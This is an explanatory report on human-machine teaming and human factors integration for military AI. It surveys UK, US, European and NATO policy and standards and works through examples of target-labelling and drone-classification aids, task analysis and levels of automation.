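# Human-machine teaming and human factors integration for AI in defence

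## What human-machine teaming and human factors integration mean

Human-machine teaming means arranging people and machines so that they depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. In defence, the machine is increasingly an AI-enabled system, meaning a military system in which AI performs at least one function, such as classifying images or recommending actions. Human factors integration (HFI) is the UK defence process for accounting for people's abilities, limits and needs when acquiring and designing a system. The United States calls broadly the same process human systems integration (HSI). Armed forces need a process like this because people remain responsible for the results, however much of the work the machine does.

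An operator may be watching video from a surveillance drone when software draws a box around a vehicle, labels it a missile launcher and shows two buttons, accept and reject. If the vehicle is about to disappear under trees, the operator has a few seconds to choose. LASR, the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, uses much the same case as its defence example of human oversight, in which software identifies objects of interest and a person has to confirm them.

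Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, for both launchers and ordinary vehicles. If 1,000 vehicles pass the camera and 20 are launchers, the software flags 19 of the launchers and 49 of the 980 ordinary vehicles, so most of its labels are wrong. An operator who catches four in five of those errors lets about 10 through. An operator who is tired, or has got used to pressing accept, might catch one in five and let 39 through, even though the model's accuracy is the same. Neither operator reviews the launcher the software missed, because no box appeared around it.

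Whether the system is safe to use therefore depends not only on its accuracy but also on how much time the operator has, what else is on the screen, what the training covered and what happens after the button press. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) names short decision times as a condition that raises the risk of failure, though this is an engineering premise and not a measurement. *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a briefing by Anthony and Boardman from the UK Ministry of Defence's HFI team, says a project has to establish whether these particular people, with this equipment and this training, can do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions.

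### How the terms relate

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, gives the most useful account of teaming. It defines teaming as a military process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both human and machine. Its example is a drone in contested airspace. The operators' rules limit what the drone may do, while the drone's own classification of targets changes what the operators decide next. Artillery, by contrast, is a tool, because its user can predict roughly what it will do and it produces no information or behaviour of its own for the user to take into account.

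Usage is not settled beyond that. Kaushal and colleagues keep "teaming" for tasks in physical space and use "collaboration" for mental work such as decision-making, which would put the operator at the screen in the second category. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, survey ten related terms and separate them mainly by how closely people and machines work together and how much the machine does independently. The two schemes don't line up. Little in the design of a real system seems to depend on choosing between them, and the broad sense of teaming covers both. (Whether anyone should call an AI a teammate is a separate dispute.)

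HFI is easier to define, although people often confuse it with related terms. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) distinguishes between human factors, human factors engineering and HFI. Human factors is the body of knowledge about what people can and cannot do, drawn from psychology, physiology, ergonomics and other fields. Human factors engineering applies that knowledge to the design of products. HFI is the management activity of systematically identifying, tracking and resolving people-related issues in a project. Its five domains are personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health hazards, and organisational and social matters. A decision in one domain often affects another, as when more automation changes how many staff a unit needs.

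Human systems integration (HSI) covers most of the same domains as human factors integration. In Anthony and Boardman's comparison, the American list adds survivability and habitability but lacks the British list's social and organisational domain.

Both processes use human-centred design, which starts from users, their tasks and the conditions of use, and repeats cycles of design and evaluation with those users. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2023) requires a programme's lead systems engineer to take this approach as part of HSI. In the launcher-spotting example, the operator and the software form the human-AI team, which must perform as a unit. Human-centred design shapes the screen and the procedure, and HFI or HSI makes someone responsible for checking that everything works together.

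### Control, attention and trust

A person is *in the loop* when the system waits for human approval before it acts, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A person is *out of the loop* when the system runs without human intervention once someone has started it. The labels apply to functions rather than whole machines, so a drone may steer itself with nobody in the loop and still wait for permission to fire. In *What, Why and When?*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) give two reasons why armed forces still keep people in or on the loop. Militaries face ethical pressure over the use of deadly force, and AI remained brittle enough that commanders had little incentive to field weapons whose behaviour they could not predict.

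A person can be in the loop and still have little control over the decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), an early concept note, warned that AI might filter information until only one rational choice remained, producing "the illusion of a human made decision". The operator with five seconds and a single labelled box is close to that position. Meaningful human control is a stronger standard, which requires people to have enough understanding, time and authority to direct a system and answer for its effects.

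Whether they can do so depends partly on *situation awareness*, which is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means, and expectation of what comes next. The drone operator may see the vehicle clearly and still not know that a friendly convoy is due on that road. It also depends on *workload*, the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity. Kaushal and colleagues expect machines to take over routine mental work and free people for harder thinking. Machines can do this, but one that needs constant checking also adds work.

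*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in a given situation. Misuse is relying on the system more than its reliability justifies, as when the operator accepts every label. Disuse is the opposite error, as when an operator who has seen too many false alarms rejects every label, including those for the 19 launchers that the software found. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 note lists four influences on trust: understanding how a system works, being able to predict it, familiarity and context. Familiarity can lead to misplaced trust, because months of use without problems can build confidence in a tool that has not yet been tried on a hard case.

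*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it has not flagged. For example, an operator may accept the system's wrong label for a lorry, or overlook a launcher it did not mark.

These conditions affect each other. The 2018 note, citing a 2003 workload analysis of people controlling several drones, reports that trust drops quickly when automation becomes less reliable, especially as each operator takes on more vehicles, and that the loss of trust then raises the operator's workload. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, by a committee advising the US government, judges that a human-AI team will not outperform people or AI alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. This is expert judgement, and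 the committee found no model that quantified how much each factor matters, so a project team cannot use the list to work out, say, how much extra training would make up for a shorter decision time.

### Three kinds of military AI

Military AI makes different demands on people depending on what it does, and three kinds cover most of the systems in question here.

Decision-support systems supply information or recommendations and leave the formal decision to a person. The launcher-spotting software is one. So are tools that propose courses of action, allocate tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces or plan logistics, all examples in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). US forces currently use another, the Maven Smart System, to search imagery and other data for possible targets. People using these systems have to judge whether to believe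 a recommendation, preferably by comparing it with another source. Errors can be hard to notice because a wrong label or plan causes no visible malfunction.

Supervisors of uncrewed vehicles must sustain their attention and intervene at the right moment. One current example is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the service intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes have been flying since 2025. Armed forces want such vehicles partly because they can field them in large numbers. Rickli and colleagues cite reports that Ukraine was losing more than 10,000 drones a month, and losses at that rate make cheap, replaceable machines attractive. Greater autonomy also lets one person supervise more vehicles and lets a vehicle carry on when an enemy jams its radio link. But the supervisor then cannot correct the vehicle while it operates on its own.

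General-purpose language models and agents are the newest kind of AI to reach large numbers of staff. An agent is software that carries out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. The Pentagon launched its platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department cleared that version for sensitive but unclassified information (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By April 2026 staff were building agents on the platform, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all adopted it as their preferred system, after mixed early reactions from users. The department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, when Fortune (2026) put the number of users at 1.7 million in a workforce of about 3 million.

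The outputs of this last kind need verification, often without a defined task to check them against. A wrong answer may read as fluently as a right one, and the British directive on dependable AI warns that such believable errors can lead people into poor decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. That looks like a weak safeguard because distrusting every output equally doesn't help people calibrate their trust to the risk of each answer, and a busy officer who has to check everything will probably end up checking very little. The kinds also overlap. When a planner asks a chatbot for three ways to attack a bridge, the chatbot becomes a decision-support system, even if nobody designed or tested it as one.

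### Where the process came from

HFI grew out of advice to equipment designers. According to Anthony and Boardman's chronology, the Royal Navy had a human factors guide by 1971, and in 1983 the Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-25, *Human Factors for Designers of Equipment*, in twelve parts for all three services. The US Army's MANPRINT ("manpower and personnel integration") programme followed in the mid-1980s. It combined planning for the number and type of soldiers a system would need with the design of its controls. The British Army adopted MANPRINT in the late 1980s, and the ministry extended it to all three services under the name HFI. In 1989 the ministry and industry formed a joint HFI working group.

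By 2000, human factors integration (HFI) was compulsory on every UK defence acquisition project, according to *Shaping the Successful Implementation of Human Factors Integration* (Harmer, Evans and Wilkinson, 2000), written from the contractor's side at BAE Systems. Making HFI compulsory did not make it work well. Anthony and Boardman list familiar complaints: projects treat HFI as a secondary duty, write requirements that nobody can test, such as "the system shall be easy to use", and bring users in too late. Understanding of users' needs tends to peak when the design can no longer be changed.

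### What changes when the machine learns

Much of that history rested on the assumptions that equipment would stay the same between major upgrades and that someone could explain its behaviour. A conventional automated system follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a person who knows the rules can predict the output. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, so the drone operator's manual cannot list the vehicles that the software will get wrong. In a note on how human-machine teams make decisions, the UK government (2024) cautions that users may be unable to predict what such a system will do even with access to its source code, and that AI agents continue to show new behaviours as they interact with the world and with each other.

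Frequent updates can also leave an operator's trust in a model poorly calibrated. Developers monitor a model after release, collect new data and retrain it. After an update, the screen may look exactly the same even though the model makes different errors, so an operator who had learned to doubt its labels on snow-covered lorries may now be doubting the wrong ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI therefore requires projects to involve users in testing after retraining as well as before first release, although it notes that the ministry's main HFI policy does not specifically address AI.

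AI systems also fail in ways that are unfamiliar to the people who have to catch the errors. Officers know roughly when a tired lookout is likely to make mistakes, such as late in the watch, in poor light, or when objects are small or distant. But a classifier may fail on a clear picture at noon because the scene differs from its training data in ways no human would notice. Systems bought from civilian suppliers are particularly prone to this, and the directive requires projects to find out how far their performance drops in harsher conditions than they were designed for. An enemy can also deliberately cause failures by feeding the system misleading inputs or corrupting its training data, so the error rate in use may be higher than the one testers measured before deployment.

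## What existing defence policy and standards require

Several human factors documents can apply to a defence project at once, and not all of them are binding. Departmental policy binds the officials and officers who run the project. A technical standard binds the supplier, usually because the contract cites it. Handbooks and white papers are not binding, although an assessor may expect a team to know them. A team buying the launcher-spotting software needs to know which documents apply, what each requires and how much the team may omit.

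In Britain, the main rules are in two Joint Service Publications, the Ministry of Defence's internal rulebooks. JSP 912 covers human factors integration (HFI) for every kind of equipment, and JSP 936 adds rules for AI. Defence Standard 00-251 applies the HFI requirements to suppliers through their contracts.

### JSP 912 and the British HFI process

Part 1 of JSP 912 is a UK Ministry of Defence directive. Its 2021 edition applies human factors integration (HFI) to all defence acquisition, including off-the-shelf purchases, technology demonstrators and upgrades. Its seven goals include managing people-related risks from the start, involving end users in design and evaluation, and putting the human side of the finished system through formal acceptance. Part 2 is guidance, and version 3.0 dates from March 2024. The web page for both parts, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration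 in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), gives May 2024 as its latest update.

Part 2 is formally guidance rather than directive, but much of it uses "shall": every project shall have an HFI plan, and every programme shall carry out an early human factors analysis. A team that treated Part 2 as optional would probably have problems at its first review. The UK Ministry of Defence lets teams adjust the depth of each activity to the size and risk of the project ("tailoring"), but it expects them to agree the changes with its HFI policy team and warns that they can drop very few activities completely.

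The process has 52 core activities in six stages:

1. The front-line command that will use the equipment defines what its people need.
2. The project team turns those needs into system requirements.
3. The project team assesses suppliers' tenders.
4. The chosen supplier designs the system in detail, under the ministry's supervision.
5. The supplier tests the system and the ministry decides whether to accept it.
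6. The ministry collects feedback from service.

Two people, each called an HFI focus, coordinate this work. One belongs to the front-line command and is unlikely to do the job full time. The other belongs to the project team. Both need at least an "awareness" of HFI, meaning enough understanding of the process to contribute and review. The guidance prefers a practitioner, because awareness is a low standard for someone who has to judge a supplier's workload analysis. If the project team's HFI focus lacks the recommended professional membership, the team leader has to appoint a qualified specialist in support.

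Most of the later effort depends on the early human factors analysis, which teams often run as a workshop. They start by reviewing earlier or similar equipment, using accident and near-miss records, user feedback and any features worth keeping. Participants then look for concerns in each of the five HFI domains, estimate how likely and serious each concern is, and propose a response. The analysis may show that the team needs to do further work, such as a task analysis or workload prediction.

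The results go into a register of risks, assumptions, issues, dependencies and opportunities, abbreviated to RAIDO. For the launcher-spotting software, the entries might look like this:

- **Risk:** operators start to accept labels without looking at the vehicle.
- **Assumption:** each operator watches one video feed.
- **Issue:** the label box covers part of the map.
- **Dependency:** training can't start until the supplier provides recordings of wrong labels.
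- **Opportunity:** the software's logs could show which vehicles operators find hardest to identify.

Each entry in the register needs an owner, a priority, a source, a plan for dealing with it and a status. Once the supplier is under contract, a joint working group reviews the register, and an entry can be closed only if the group agrees and there is evidence that the problem has been resolved. This is probably the most useful part of the process for an AI project, because worries about over-reliance are easy to raise in a meeting and then forget, and the register makes a named person responsible for them.

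The team also writes a *target audience description*, a profile of the people who will operate, maintain and support the system. It covers their physical and psychological characteristics, their organisation, how the service selects them and what training they need. If the launcher software used colour to show its confidence, the profile would need to record whether the service screens these operators for colour vision.

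The front-line command and the project team each plan their own HFI activities, and the supplier submits a separate HFI plan with its tender. The supplier must state in its plan which methods it will use and why, and when the work will happen relative to design reviews and acceptance tests. When the ministry approves this plan, it accepts the proposed way of working but does not commit to accepting the system.

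Projects should build up evidence well before acceptance. The ministry scores project maturity on a nine-step scale across disciplines including HFI. By step 2, the project should have clearly defined the human roles in the system. At step 7, it demonstrates a prototype in a realistic simulation. It reaches step 9 after a demonstration under operational conditions with the actual personnel, procedures and training.

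During acceptance, the supplier typically runs the tests. The project team's HFI focus checks the test specifications, watches the tests and judges whether the reports are fair. A matrix links every requirement to its evidence. If the system misses a human factors requirement, the supplier has to quantify and justify the shortfall, and the HFI focus advises the team leader on how it would affect the system in use. The leader remains responsible for getting the system accepted into service.

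By then the design is mostly fixed, so an unmet requirement can easily become a restriction that users have to accept. The ministry's example is equipment that fits only a limited range of body sizes, so the personnel branch has to manage the problem through recruitment and selection. For the launcher software, the equivalent might be a rule against using it over snow.

### How Defence Standard 00-251 reaches the supplier

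JSP 912 is a policy for officials and does not bind companies, so Part 1 requires the UK Ministry of Defence to contract suppliers' human factors integration (HFI) work against Defence Standard 00-251. The ministry published Issue 2 of the standard in December 2021. It sets out its requirements as an arrangement between an "Acquirer", the ministry, and a "Supplier".

The standard provides generic requirements of three types, which the ministry adapts to each project:

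- **User requirements** describe what people need in order to contribute to the military task. The launcher operators might need to judge a label before the vehicle disappears.
- **System requirements** describe what the equipment and its people together must achieve, with a measure of performance. Trained operators might have to reject 80% of wrong labels within five seconds, four hours into a shift.
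- **Process requirements** describe the work the supplier has to do, such as producing an HFI plan and involving users in evaluation.

The generic system requirements are deliberately broad and become testable only when the project team adapts them. For each one, the HFI focus has to agree an owner, minimum and target levels of performance, a priority and a way of showing compliance. The team therefore has to discuss how many wrong labels it will accept, which it might prefer to avoid.

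The team may leave out process requirements that do not fit, but it has to justify each exclusion and get the HFI policy team's agreement. Bidders must submit at least an HFI plan and a statement of compliance against every process and system requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence also expects a supplier's human factors engineers to hold, or be eligible for, registered membership of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. If a subcontractor has no such specialist, the main supplier has to provide human factors support.

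The guidance warns project teams that over-specifying the work leads to "valueless reports" and takes time away from useful analysis.

### What JSP 936 adds for AI

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, defines "must" as a compulsory requirement and "should" as recommended good practice that teams apply as far as possible. Version 1.1 of November 2024 appears to be the latest public text. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due about now.

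Its chapter on human/AI teams has only 17 paragraphs. The compulsory parts are these:

- The project must apply a recognised method of human-centred design throughout the system's life, including its introduction into service and later updates.
- A project developing or acquiring military capability must use the HFI process in JSP 912.
- It must identify the users and their characteristics. "Users" here includes maintainers, support staff and people whom the system affects.
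- It must turn users' needs into requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in development and testing.
- It must analyse how the system divides functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy.

The last of these is the most specific to AI. The analysis has to show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It also has to explain how people contribute to safety, performance and resilience and help to prevent bias, and how the design supports them. The results then feed into the safety case and the legal review. For the launcher software, the team would have to show how the screen and the time available make a real check possible, not just write "operator confirms target" in a box on a diagram.

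Much of the rest is advice. Projects should fund and manage human-centred design properly, and apply principles of transparency and explainability to the interface. They should consider from the start how the system will change the number, location and skills of staff.

The chapter calls suitable user training "critical" and says it is "essential" that training include unusual cases that push people back to other ways of working, but neither word has a defined status. It says the training needs analysis "should" include users' need to understand the system's limits and calibrate their trust in it. A later chapter makes it compulsory to train and supervise all staff until they are competent. A team that taught operators which buttons to press but never showed them a wrong label would therefore be ignoring strong advice, though it would be harder to prove that the team had broken a specific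 rule.

Other chapters add duties that affect the human-AI team. For every agreed context of use, the project must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. It must work out how much each group, from designers to operators, needs to understand. Where software advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information, and a subject expert should make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines how senior the approver must be. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

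The directive allows some flexibility even where it uses "must". A cover note describes it as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't comply has to understand the resulting risk and plan how to reach compliance. This is reasonable for a new field, but an auditor who finds a missing analysis then has to ask whether someone assessed and accepted the gap.

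The directive covers language models in human resources applications as well as decision-support tools. It excludes common office tools when the risk from the material they produce is low. A planner's use of an office assistant to tidy up a memo therefore falls outside it. The exemption is unlikely to apply once the planner uses the same assistant for decision support, so somebody has to notice when its use changes.

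JSP 936 was also meant to have a second part with practical guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a web page accompanying a research tool developed with the ministry's science laboratory, describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not currently available to the public, which is a problem for a small company bidding for its first defence contract.

The Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook (AIPH) gives suppliers more practical guidance, with templates and checklists for each stage of an AI system's life, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The handbook recommends involving business, technical and user groups so that testing covers operational as well as technical concerns. Under the handbook, developers should consider people's needs and limits from defining the problem through to use. Its material on law, ethics and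 governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

The most relevant templates are the *model card*, which records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and the *system card*, which covers the wider system and its environment. For the launcher software, the model card would give the 95% accuracy figure, and the system card would record that an operator has five seconds to check a label and has to watch a second screen. The AIPH is a guide and creates no new legal duty, but it shows suppliers what evidence the ministry is likely to want.

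### The American rules

The US Department of Defense sets its general policy on human systems integration (HSI) in DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022). The instruction makes HSI part of running an acquisition programme, so that programme managers plan for people alongside cost and engineering. It complements the engineering rules in DoD Instruction 5000.88. A separate policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, covers human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

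Two military standards shape what contractors do. MIL-STD-46855A (2011) covers the process of human engineering during analysis, design and testing, including how a contractor allocates functions, studies critical tasks and estimates workload. MIL-STD-1472H (2020) gives design criteria for the product's displays, controls, alarms, labels and workspaces.

A team needs both kinds of standard. In the launcher example, MIL-STD-1472H would help the team decide the text size and the spacing of the accept and reject buttons. The analysis under MIL-STD-46855A should show whether the operator has time to read the text. Both standards are older than the chatbots and agents that American staff now use, and their requirements apply to military equipment in general.

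Contractors may also work to *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (SAE6906A, 2023), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It covers the HSI work of main contractors and subcontractors, while departmental rules cover the government's own work. It numbers each "shall" statement so that a programme can select the ones it needs, and it includes advice on matching them to the Pentagon's different acquisition routes.

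Under SAE6906A, programmes should also use the latest edition of the standards it lists, unless the contract cites a particular revision. A project already under way may therefore be held to an older edition. A team that wants a newer requirement has to check whether the contract already includes it, or negotiate a change.

### European and NATO guidance

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) is a white paper from the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU states. Its human factors annex works through one imagined mission. The annex is guidance for people designing and buying systems, and places no contractual duty on them.

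In the story, a drone operator is helping defend a position against armoured vehicles. This is only her third time in the field using a drone with autonomous tracking and attack functions. Its software cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones, so she keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own side. Near the target the video becomes unreliable, and a teammate reports that another operator has just lost his connection during a manual attack. She switches to autonomous mode and confirms the target. Her video cuts out several hundred metres before the drone reaches the vehicle, and she learns of the hit only from her teammate, who has a feed from another aircraft.

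The agency's working group then traces the effects of the AI beyond the operator's screen, on the task, the individual, the team, the organisation and the wider system of national standards and regulation. The operator needs some estimate of whether the drone can hit a moving vehicle in dust. Her training has to cover what the drone will do if it loses its target, such as whether it looks for another. Troops under its flight path may be uneasy about an armed autonomous drone overhead, and other units may have to spend time telling her what happened. Nobody can abort the attack once the link is lost, so commanders need to settle the rules before launch.

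The annex is more useful for raising questions than for settling them. It lists lower workload and better situation awareness as benefits, but higher workload and worse situation awareness as harms when the connection fails. Both could occur at different moments of a mission, and an imagined case can't show which effect is larger. Some of the benefits also require a more capable machine than the drone in the story. The working group suggests that a system could attack only infrastructure and hold back when it detects people, but this drone can't even recognise its own side's vehicles. A project team could still use the case to prompt discussion in its early human factors workshop.

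NATO offers little that a project could put straight into a contract. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in JSP 936 in 2024 that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, gives military users practical advice but carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO policy.

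When British teams use AI from another country, the senior officer responsible for AI in their organisation must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if an ally has already approved it. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with a partner. Before sharing it, that officer should check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be consistent with the same policy.

The table sets out the main documents. "Through the contract" means that a company has to comply when its contract includes the document.

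| Document | Who is bound | What it demands about people | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 912 | UK ministry staff | HFI plan, early analysis, register, user involvement, formal acceptance | No |
| Def Stan 00-251 | UK suppliers, through the contract | Adapted user, system and process requirements | No |
| JSP 936 | UK ministry staff; suppliers through the contract | Human-centred design, division of functions, user testing; advice on staffing and training | Yes |
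| AIPH | Nobody | Evidence that developers have considered human needs, limits and risks | Yes |
| DoDI 5000.95 | US defence organisations | HSI planning and management in acquisition | No |
| MIL-STD-46855A | US contractors, through the contract | Human engineering in analysis, design and testing | No |
| MIL-STD-1472H | US contractors, through the contract | Design criteria for displays, controls and workspaces | No |
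| SAE6906A | US contractors, through the contract | HSI activities by main contractors and subcontractors | No |
| ISO 9241-210 | Nobody, unless a policy or contract adopts it | Repeated design and evaluation with users | No |
| European Defence Agency annex | Nobody | Attention to effects on individuals, teams and organisations | Yes |

### Where the human-centred design cycle fits

JSP 912 takes its definition of human-centred design from the international standard ISO 9241-210. JSP 936 lists the standard as a reference but lets projects choose another recognised approach. The standard describes four linked activities: understanding the context of use, specifying users' requirements, producing designs, and evaluating those designs against the requirements. If an evaluation reveals a problem, the team goes back to whichever activity needs correcting.

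The British process records the *context of use* before there is a supplier. The front-line command describes how it intends to use the new equipment, and the target audience description records who will use it. In the launcher example, the team should learn at this stage that operators work at night, watch two screens and sometimes lose the video. If the team leaves out the second screen, the supplier may design a good display for an operator who has no other screen to watch.

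*Requirements* are then written into the user and system requirements documents, with help from Defence Standard 00-251. *Design* is mainly the supplier's job. The ministry expects the supplier to build models, prototypes or demonstrations that representative users can try. *Evaluation* starts with those early trials and continues through acceptance into service. If operators in a trial keep accepting wrong labels because the on-screen box hides the vehicle's outline, the supplier can move the box and test again. If the operators still don't have enough time to check the labels, the team may need to change the requirement or give the decision to someone else.

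Contracts make that second kind of change difficult. The ISO cycle assumes that a team's requirements will change as it learns, while a contract fixes a price for meeting requirements already agreed. Under JSP 912, the ministry and supplier negotiate whether a new requirement falls within the original scope and price, and may need to amend the contract. The ministry's guidance favours a staged approach when a project is very uncertain. The ministry can place separate contracts for successive stages, or one long contract with break points, and require evidence of maturity before moving on. This seems much safer than fixing everything at the start when a system's errors are hard to predict before users try it.

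Faster procurement leaves less room for the cycle. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK Ministry of Defence has put software, AI and off-the-shelf purchases through a three-month fast track since April 2026, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. JSP 912 still applies to off-the-shelf products, but the supplier has already made most of the design decisions. The ministry advises identifying the risks in the existing design and any changes needed for military use, and putting more effort into personnel and training, because people may have to adapt to the product. If the team can try the real software during the tender, that may be its best chance to find out how much users will have to adapt.

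## Analysing the work and dividing it between people and AI

A project team can't write a testable requirement for a human-AI team until it knows what the job involves and who will do each part. The project team starts by describing the context of use and breaking the job into tasks. It then allocates functions to people, the AI or both, works out how the people and the AI depend on each other, and turns the results into requirements.

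Suppose an air base is buying an aid that classifies drones approaching its perimeter. Radar and cameras detect about 200 contacts a shift, of which 10 (5%) are hostile. The other 190 are the base's own drones, civilian quadcopters and birds that resemble drones on radar. The aid labels each contact "hostile" or "not hostile" and an operator checks the label. A duty officer then decides whether to jam the drone, shoot it down or leave it alone.

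### Describing the job

The context of use at the base includes conditions that an equipment list would leave out. The operator works nights, answers a radio and sometimes covers for a colleague, and the base's own drones take off at short notice. Contacts also arrive unevenly, so the figure of 200 a shift is a poor guide to the worst ten minutes, when a flock of birds and several drones may appear together. The team should describe those ten minutes in detail, because the operator has to be able to cope with them.

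Task analysis then breaks the job down, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) points to three established methods. Hierarchical task analysis divides a complex task into smaller ones. At the base, "deal with a contact" might become detecting it, identifying it, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking the result. Cognitive task analysis adds the knowledge and reasoning each step requires, such as how an experienced operator tells a gull from a small drone. Goal-directed task analysis is a form of cognitive task analysis that includes what people need for situation awareness. It would show that the operator has to know where the base's own drones are before judging whether a contact is hostile.

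Much of this knowledge has to come from users, who may never have put it into words. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) provides an interview format for drawing it out, called a knowledge audit, which teams can adapt, and step-by-step instructions for planning and running the sessions. McDermott and colleagues wrote the guide at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, with a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory. For the base, asking an operator about the last contact they got wrong will probably produce more useful material than asking what features they would like.

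### Stages and levels of automation

The oldest way to allocate functions is to compare what people and machines are good at. Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up a well-known list of these strengths in 1951, and the idea is still in use. A UK government note from 2024 assigns analysis of large amounts of data to AI, and leaves uncertain matters to human creativity, intuition and experience. At the base, the aid would sort the routine contacts and the operator would handle the odd ones. But someone first has to notice that a contact is odd, and a list of strengths doesn't establish whether that should be the operator's job or the aid's.

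*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system can collect data with almost no human help and still leave every decision to a person.

The levels for deciding and acting come from a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for controlling undersea vehicles. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces the version in the 2000 paper. In outline, the steps are:

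1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the option, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
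10. It decides and acts with no human involvement.

Level 5 is roughly what people call "human in the loop", and level 6 is one form of "human on the loop".

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In their procedure, designers pick a provisional level of automation for each function and check its likely effects on workload, situation awareness, over-reliance and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and revise the level if necessary.

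For the base, a first allocation might look like this:

| Function | What the aid does | What people do | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Tracks every contact and points a camera at it | Operator can redirect the camera | High |
| Analysing information | Labels each contact hostile or not hostile | Operator checks every label and can change it | Medium |
| Deciding | Nothing | Duty officer chooses the response | None (level 1) |
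| Acting | Aims the jammer after an order | Duty officer gives the order and can cancel it | Low until the order, then high |

The entry "checks every label" has the largest consequences. If the operator saw only the contacts labelled hostile, there would be far fewer checks, but nobody would review hostile drones labelled harmless, as happened with the missed launcher. The team accepted about 200 checks a shift to guard against that error.

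Heavy automation of analysis can reduce human control even when the decision itself stays at level 1, as in the third row. A hurried duty officer may treat the word "hostile" as the decision, much like the launcher operator with five seconds and a single labelled box.

### Objections to fixed levels

Levels make an allocation easy to write down and put in a contract, but it is disputed whether they help a designer predict how people will perform.

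The case for prediction rests largely on a 2014 analysis that combined 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a higher degree of automation ("DOA") went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the effect holds at the base, each extra job given to the aid will make ordinary nights easier but leave the operator less able to cope when the aid breaks down.

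Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that it holds in work this complex. Only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. One of these found that routine performance improved with more automation, one found that it got worse, and two found no clear trend. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the operators' task performance did not change and their situation awareness improved.

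They also report that some industries have tried levels and given them up. An American aviation working group found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels in their operating policies. The airlines dropped them after finding that pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

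Jamieson and Skraaning also object that levels of automation distract designers from other questions, such as whether one crew member should deal with an automated system or the whole crew should hear the exchange. At the base, the team has to choose whether the duty officer sees the aid's label directly or gets an assessment from the operator. No level on the scale covers that choice. It may matter a good deal, because an officer who has already seen "hostile" on a screen may not wait for the operator's check.

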